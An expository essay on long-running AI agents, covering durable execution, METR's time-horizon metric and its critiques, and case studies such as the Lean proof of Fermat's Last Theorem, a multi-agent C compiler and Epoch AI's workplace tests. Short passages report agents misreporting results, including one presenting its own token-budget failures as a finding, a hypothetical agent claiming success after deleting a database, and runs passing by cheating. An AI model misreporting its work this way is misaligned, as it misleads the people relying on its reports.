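The record has to include the model's choices because a model may answer differently if asked again. Suppose the manager approves 500 bearings from one supplier, and after a crash the model proposes a different supplier. The approval would apply to an order the manager has never seen. Dresher (2026), in *Durable Task in the Real World*, a post on a Microsoft developer blog, says the developer's own application remains responsible for tracking exactly which proposal a person approved.

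Durable execution can repeat an action that succeeded but was never recorded. If the supplier accepts the order but the server crashes before the software records the confirmation, the restarted program may place the order again. Dresher warns developers not to assume that an outside action happened exactly once just because the record looks complete. Similarly, when a payment times out, the charge may have gone through even though no reply arrived. A common remedy is to give each order a unique number so that the supplier's system can recognise and ignore repeats.

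The agent also needs memory that carries over between sessions, but the notes and summaries that provide it can distort the agent's understanding of the job. Osmani warns that a goal loses detail when the scaffold summarises it repeatedly, and that an agent can learn a shortcut from a few unusual cases and apply it widely. For example, an ordering agent that skipped the second quote in two emergencies might stop asking for second quotes altogether.

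### Recovered but still wrong

Durable execution preserves an agent's mistakes along with the rest of its work, so recovering from a crash doesn't correct them. If the agent ordered 5,000 bearings instead of 500, the restarted program would treat the order as complete and wait for 5,000 bearings.

A step that was right at the time can also become wrong during a long wait. Prakash notes that after the agent has placed the order, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or never answer. Suppose the manager approved £10,000 and the supplier now wants £12,000. The record shows the approval as a completed step, so the program won't repeat that step unless the developer has programmed it to compare the new price with the approved one. Prakash also says that durable execution doesn't solve the problem of changes to the agent's code. An update in the second week could leave the program with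 steps that no longer match its record.

A run that ends without an error message is also weak evidence of success. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, car insurance and IT support. The test checked the simulated company's records and failed any attempt that left out a required change or made an extra one. Many failed attempts ended normally after a series of valid actions, so a supervisor who looked only for crashes and error messages would have missed them.

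Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and it succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. If every attempt had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so the failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. On the tasks it failed at least once, it failed roughly 64% of the time, which suggests that restarting a failed job will often produce another failure.

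### Jobs that never finish

Elapsed time is only meaningful for a job that ends. A single order for bearings ends when the goods arrive, but keeping the factory supplied with bearings is a standing responsibility with no final step. Osmani similarly distinguishes a process that runs for a long time from an agent whose identity outlasts any one task.

When an agent has a standing responsibility, such as keeping a factory stocked with parts, elapsed time is the number of days since someone switched it on. The factory's manager would learn more from how often parts ran out over a year, how much the agent spent and how many orders needed a person's help.

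OpenAI has been testing a feature that would move its coding agent, Codex, from finite tasks towards ongoing responsibilities. In August 2026, Wired found references to a "Persistent mode" in Codex's public code. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), the agent would keep working in this mode until someone "put it to sleep", and would create follow-up tasks for itself. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of Wired's report, says that existing modes stop after minutes or hours even if the task is unfinished.

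According to the instructions in the code, the agent should keep working after it answers a request, choosing what to do next based on its past interactions with the user and what it knows about them. It can also message the user unprompted, but only sparingly. The agent would get no new permissions in this mode and would still need the user's approval to change anything outside the user's own systems. 凤凰网科技 also reports that the mode appears to be among the Codex settings that use the most compute.

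OpenAI confirmed to Wired that it was testing the feature but said it had no immediate plans to release it, and apparently had still not released it by early December 2026. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* presents the mode as a way to get work done while the user sleeps. Whether it would depends on the tasks the agent sets itself. An agent could run in Persistent mode for a month and only check an empty inbox, so a fair trial would have to count how many of its self-assigned tasks the user was glad it had done.

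## The length of task an agent can finish

METR's *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent has about an even chance of success, is the most widely cited evidence of how fast agents are improving. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, considers the underlying benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the longest time horizon of any public model had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

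### Timing people, then testing agents

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which works like this:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear criteria for success that a program can check.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents.
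3. It combines the successful times for each task into a single task length. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
4. It puts a model in a scaffold and runs the resulting agent on every task several times, usually six or eight. Each run either passes or fails, and staff look for runs that passed by cheating.
5. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

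METR combines the human times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

### The formula

The curve in the last step is

*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the task length, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural ones, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula simplifies to

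*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

so a task of length *h* gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make each agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks belong to a family, and METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Solving the formula for *t* gives the time horizon at any other success rate:

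*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

If *h* is 27 hours and we assume that *β* is 0.6, we can calculate the time horizon for an 80% success rate. At that rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the 80% time horizon is about a tenth of *h*, or 2.7 hours. So an agent that can do three days' work half the time can do only a morning's work 80% of the time. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, imply almost the same *β*, so the assumption is realistic for at least one recent model.

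The 80% time horizon depends on *β* as well as on the 50% time horizon. If *β* were 1.2, the same agent, with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours, would have an 80% time horizon of about 8.5 hours.

### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. Suppose that every part of a task that would take a person an hour carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the result. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by *h*:

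*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. With a half-life of 27 hours, it has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. The two models agree at 50% but differ greatly at the success rates a business might want:

| Required success rate | METR's curve, with *β* = 0.6 | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 2.7 hours | 8.7 hours |
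| 90% | 42 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 46 seconds | 23 minutes |

The two models' horizons at 99% success differ by a factor of about 30. Their predictions also differ for very long tasks, such as one of 108 hours, four times the 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 30% for that task, and Ord's predicts 6%.

Ord no longer believes that the failure rate is constant. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord changed his mind after later analyses fitted a more flexible curve,

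*p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*),

where *s* sets the scale and *κ* determines whether the failure rate changes. If *κ* is 1, the rate is constant and this is Ord's original model. If *κ* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. One of the analyses estimated *κ* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

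Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a falling failure rate can appear even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose that half of all tasks are treacherous, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are straightforward, with a half-life of 100 hours. The failure rate is constant within every task. Across all tasks, though, the agent fails 25% of one-hour tasks, while its success rate is only about 4% lower on five-hour tasks than on four-hour ones. By four hours, the agent has already failed nearly all the treacherous tasks, so its remaining successes are mostly on straightforward ones. Zhao proves that any METR curve with *β* of 1 or less could come from a mixture of this kind. The 27-hour example meets this condition, so its shallow curve is compatible with a constant failure rate within each task.

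Repeated runs at the same task give more information about how the risk of failure changes during it. If the failure rate is constant within each task and the runs are independent, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. On METR's curve for the 27-hour agent, both runs at a 27-hour task would then succeed about 40% of the time. A higher figure would suggest that the risk rises during a task. Zhao reports that another research team used repeated runs in METR's data to correct for differences between tasks and found a rising risk, the opposite of Ord's later view.

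Even this inference assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many and comparing accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The models did worse on those steps in the longer version every time. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software projects, but the results are a good reason not to treat a long task as a short one with more steps added.

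The results also don't clearly favour either curve as a summary. In March 2026, METR compared several curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results. The flexible curve that includes Ord's as a special case did about as well as METR's own. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares a constant-rate model with METR's on mathematical programming problems, and finds that they rank AI models similarly and give time horizons of the same order of magnitude. Both curves can describe the middle of the range, where there are plenty of successes and failures, but the choice between them matters most at a 99% success rate, where the data are weakest.

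### Why 50% says little about leaving an agent alone

Thomas Kwa, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, lists the method's limitations in a piece published by METR (2026). Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when reliability is critical and the result is hard to check. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

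METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, since an agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of them. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If a broken scoring program made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero. The 46 seconds and 23 minutes in the table are therefore useful for comparing the two formulas, but not as forecasts of what an actual agent can do.

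An agent with a 50% success rate may pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed every run on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This makes the agent more useful than one with an even chance on every task, if the user can recognise in advance which tasks it will pass. If the user can't, running it again after a failure will often produce the same failure, as Guy's tests on business tasks also suggested.

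The scores also don't reflect what happens when an agent fails. An agent that stops and admits it is stuck gets the same failing score as one that deletes a database and reports success. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended needs to know which kind of failure is more likely, and a time horizon doesn't measure that at any success rate.

### METR's results in November 2026

In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled every six or seven months since 2019. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. That set also became too easy for models, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

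The November update uses newer and harder tasks, some estimated to take people much longer than the earlier ones. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

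Some news reports gave a longer figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is normally about 40 hours. METR's own figure of 27 hours, or about three and a half eight-hour days, is the better one to use.

On the original trend, the 50% time horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours, by METR's count) in 2030. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there around September 2027. The 2027 date is a simple extrapolation that assumes the recent pace continues.

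Forecasts for 2026 show how hard this is to predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who works at METR, raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in March, after Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. The November figure is much closer to the January forecast, but METR used different tasks to measure it, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better.

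#### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested models on tasks without easily checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

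Reports of the evaluation-design test conflict. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, but Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models had reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being something its researchers would use. But Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with any model being even slightly above it. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models have probably improved at designing evaluations but are still much weaker at it than at programming tasks whose results can be checked.

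The way models are trained plausibly explains the difference. Developers train them partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check the answer. A new research direction may take months to prove good or bad, so it provides little to train on. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the models Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees.

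### Too few long tasks

Until the November update, METR had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so a few tasks could change a result considerably. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a time horizon of only 59 minutes. Its success curve was lower overall because it failed every task between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, mostly cybersecurity contests.

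Because of how METR fits its curve, an agent's 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and METR's formula can fit such failures only by making the curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

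METR publishes wide margins of error to reflect the shortage of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even that doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all the difference came from a handful of research engineering tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at that kind of work.

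Kwa replies that the trend matters more than any single model's score. Measured time horizons range from seconds to many hours, so an error of a factor of two barely changes the estimated rate of growth. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that agents have improved very quickly, but it doesn't help a company judge whether a particular agent can handle a 12-hour job.

### How long does a task take a person?

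METR's curve treats each task length as exact, but people differ a lot in how quickly they work. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had to rely on such expert estimates for 29% of its 228 tasks.

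The errors don't cancel out, because the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky guesses. An agent that passes those tasks gets credit for more work than it did. METR tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise to the task lengths, measuring how the time horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. On average, this lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40% with the standard curve. The correction is very uncertain, because adding the same amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the result.

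Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, making time horizons shorter. If three people give up on a task after six hours and a fourth solves it in two, METR records a length of two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

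ErnestScribbler's other main result supports Kwa's defence of the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error in human times could move individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

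The people METR timed also knew little about the projects they were working on, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An engineer who has maintained a program for years might fix in half an hour a fault that takes a freelancer two hours. For that engineer's employer, a two-hour time horizon would then correspond to tasks the engineer finishes in half an hour. METR replies that the agents have no background knowledge either, so the comparison is fair. That is a good answer for measuring agents against people, but anyone using the figure to plan staffing would still need to convert it to the time their own staff would take.

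### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks for success, which real work often lacks. METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. Kwa points out that developers can train on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate what the models can do.

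Time horizons also vary by subject. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), they ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, mathematics and science questions. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some kinds of work, how long a task takes a person hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed, so a time horizon means very little.

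METR responds that the growth looks similar in other fields, though the levels differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes this for research work inside AI companies. Naam compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

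The 33-fold gap is partly due to differences in the kinds of work measured, and Naam estimated METR's side from a general index of AI capabilities rather than direct tests. The slower growth is a more serious challenge, because METR and its defenders rely on the trend being sound even if individual figures are not. Four months of data from one company are too little to overturn the trend, but they make a doubling every 3.6 months a doubtful assumption for work outside METR's tests.

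### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this on the January set of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take.

They found that among tasks that take a person two to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for an AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Their curves predicted hidden results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried, and most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of two to 15 minutes.

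The correction affects older models most. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without using human task times, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly reproduced METR's chart. So the chart seems to record progress well, even where its labels in hours are misleading.

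For current models, it matters whether difficulty levels off again beyond the longest tasks studied. If 30-hour and 100-hour tasks are about equally difficult for AI, a small improvement could triple a model's time horizon. If difficulty rises steeply instead, a big improvement might barely change it. The older data can't show which is true, because none of those tasks took longer than 30 hours.

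There is a separate dispute over METR's 80% time horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that they are about ten times too high because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas real tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that an 80% time horizon should average over that variation. But METR's comparison of curves suggests that its 80% figures for recent models may be too low, by as much as half. METR also fits its curve to all the results together, so the curve should already reflect the mixture of easy and hard tasks, and a tenfold error seems unlikely. Still, the disagreement is a reason to treat a published 80% time horizon as approximate.

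### A thousand one-hour problems

If an agent is given 1,000 separate mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, even though one person would need 1,000 hours to finish the set. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of the agent, could each take one problem and finish within the hour. A mistake in one problem wouldn't affect the others, and solving one wouldn't require remembering another. METR treats searching ten million words for a few facts the same way, because many people could divide up the text.

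METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault. The next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed, so adding people doesn't help much. An agent with a time horizon of a few hours might therefore complete 1,000 hours' worth of separate problems and still fail at one 40-hour debugging task.

Many real projects fall somewhere between these examples. Cotra argues that longer projects are usually easier to divide. Several people can't sensibly share the work of fixing one failing test, but they can share a month-long job such as building an online shop, with one person writing the checkout and another the stock system. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

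If that is right, agents might not need a year-long time horizon to complete a year-long project. Once they could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one agent could divide up the project and others could complete the parts, with written records linking their work. Kwa also doubts that a time horizon of several years has a clear meaning. It might describe an agent that works alone for three years or one that gets regular feedback from a manager, and METR's tasks can't distinguish the two because they don't include exchanges with a person.

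Cotra doesn't expect the division of labour to work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways their written plans don't capture. Cotra estimates that dividing a six-month project into parts clear enough to complete without that understanding could itself be a two-month task.

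## What agents have done over days and in professional work

If Cotra is right that most large software projects are bundles of smaller tasks, a team of agents should be able to finish a project far too long for any one of them. Teams of Claude agents finished two such projects in 2026. Anthropic describes how one team rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how another wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Ilin's *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a third project of similar length, a Lean proof about charged plasma, which a mathematician directed much more closely.

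| | Fermat's Last Theorem | C compiler | Plasma proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 11 days | 2 weeks | 10 days |
| Agents | Dozens of Claude agents | 16 Claude agents | A coding agent, helped by a reasoning model and a specialised prover |
| What people did | Wrote the one-line goal and occasionally set priorities | Wrote the tests and improved them during the run | Sent 229 prompts |
| Cost | About 6 billion output tokens; no published price | Just under $20,000 | $200 |
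| Automatic check | Lean | Test suites and an established compiler | Lean |
| Result | A complete proof | A compiler that can build Linux, with gaps | A complete proof |

Ilin gave 229 prompts over ten days, an average of almost one an hour, day and night. Only the other two projects involved long stretches without direction, though all three could truthfully be advertised as AI that "worked for over a week".

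### A proof of 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years, because Lean requires every step, including the obvious ones that a proof written for people skips.

The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Its main idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. In outline, it works like this:

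1. The theorem goes at the top of the tree.
2. An agent proposes simpler statements that would together imply the theorem.
3. Other agents check whether those statements are true as written.
4. An agent proves that the simpler statements do imply the theorem, and Lean checks this proof.
5. Agents choose from the statements that still need proofs, and either prove them outright or divide them again.
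6. When no statement below the theorem is still open, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

Any agent could consult the tree to see what still needed doing, so none of them had to remember the whole project.

The agents reviewed each other's statements because Lean can reject a faulty proof but doesn't flag when an agent is trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, gives an example from the last morning. One agent approved a false statement after arguing that it would hold in a certain case. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before work on a proof had started.

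The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of one major component, but finished it that evening. People contributed no mathematics beyond the goal, though they sent some encouragement and short messages about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The platform marked the theorem as proved at 10 pm on the eleventh day. It checks one statement at a time, so it had not yet checked the whole proof, and one of the agents warned the team about this in the team's chat. Anthropic then rechecked all 29,511 theorems, and two independent checking programs examined the result. One of them compared the theorem's statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, and confirmed that the agents had proved the right theorem.

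Programs that check proofs can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that made a false proof possible. Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code produced different results for the same piece of text. This amounts to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. It should not affect Claude's proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, because a proof that relies on compiled code in this way needs an extra one.

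Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and said it was robust enough for others to build on. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also says we learn nothing about mathematics from it. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two existing projects, one of them Buzzard's. They had to work out thousands of smaller steps themselves, but they started with a theorem already known to be true and a rough outline of its proof.

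Their code also isn't in a form that Mathlib would accept. It runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib, and about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines come from the failed attempts.

Later runs needed less time or money. Three agents on ordinary Claude subscriptions formalised a smaller result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that by November newer models had cut the Fermat run from 11 days to 30 hours.

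### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the C programming language that could compile Linux. The agents had no internet access. The scaffold was an endless loop that, whenever an agent finished a session, started a new one in an empty workspace with a fresh copy of the shared code. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and the others then had to choose a different task.

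The two weeks of work took nearly 2,000 sessions. If all 16 agents ran without a break, the average session lasted about 16 × 14 × 24 / 2,000 = 2.7 hours. The run therefore consisted of many short jobs, connected by the code, the agents' notes and the tests. This fits Cotra's view that agents can complete a project without a time horizon that matches its full length.

Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", which is true of individual sessions but not of the whole project. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests, watching for the agents' mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. When the agents began to break old features each time they added a new one, Carlini set up an automatic check that rejected such changes.

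A more serious problem came when the agents moved on to Linux. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test. Compiling Linux was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If Linux ran, the selected files were fine. If it crashed, the agent could narrow down which of those files was responsible. With different selections, the agents could look for different bugs at the same time. An expert had to notice that the agents were stuck and invent a way to divide the work, so the run doesn't show that the agents could have finished alone.

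The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the code it produced for one step in starting Linux was more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so it uses GCC for that step. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked.

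Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed but argued that good software depends on judgment and clear design and that these matter more once AI can write the code.

### Shops run by Claude

A shop's goal is simply to make a profit, but no program can check whether today's prices are right. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, had a single Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts.

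In a second phase later that year, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking costs, and added other agents, including a "chief executive". Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. This let the agent check each sale instead of waiting for the monthly accounts.

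Andon Labs has since let Claude manage human employees at Andon Market, a store in San Francisco. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarises a report in Time, describes how Claude fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Claude was slow to act because the employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory. A human manager who forgot a rule would probably still remember that there was a handbook to check.

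### Five months of scheduled coding

In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a more routine arrangement. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude agent that goes through the open problems in eight of Holloran's software projects, most urgent first, and gives each one to another agent, which writes the code and runs the project's tests. A third agent reviews the changes without seeing the reasoning behind them, because a model reviewing its own work "mostly agrees with itself". The coding agent keeps making corrections until the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

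The agents can propose changes, but only Holloran can accept them. After one run in November, Holloran accepted 33 of 36 proposals within a few hours. That is a high rate, but if "a few hours" means three, Holloran spent less than six minutes on each proposal on average. The project's five-month length is also weak evidence of how long the agents work alone, since a new run starts every four or five hours and Holloran makes any decision that the agents shouldn't guess at.

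### Eleven tasks from a research group

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. The October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, used 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and designing research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

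Epoch's researchers scored the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch published another round in November with newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. According to Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. Two Claude models matched the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

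A model can easily meet an average of 82% of the requirements without completing any task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean a task is 65% of the way to automation. A person still has to find and correct each mistake.

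The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but didn't allow them enough tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another case, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded chart that was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

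In November, the models still reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a particular problem for an agent that has to check its own results.

Epoch's test is useful because its staff know what good work in their jobs looks like, but it covers only a few tasks at a single organisation. No model passed any task, but Epoch had already removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes every task that models master, the remaining tasks will always look unautomated. The average scores are a better guide to progress, at least between rounds that use the same tasks.

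### Freelance projects and simulated workdays

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game design. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

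At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (about six of the 240), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% (about four). Poor quality was the most common fault, affecting nearly half of the rejected work, and about a third was incomplete. Epoch AI later noted that the first round had probably understated what the models could do. Researchers have since improved the setup, but Epoch still put the top scores at under 5%. That figure predates the models in Epoch's own test, so it is a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

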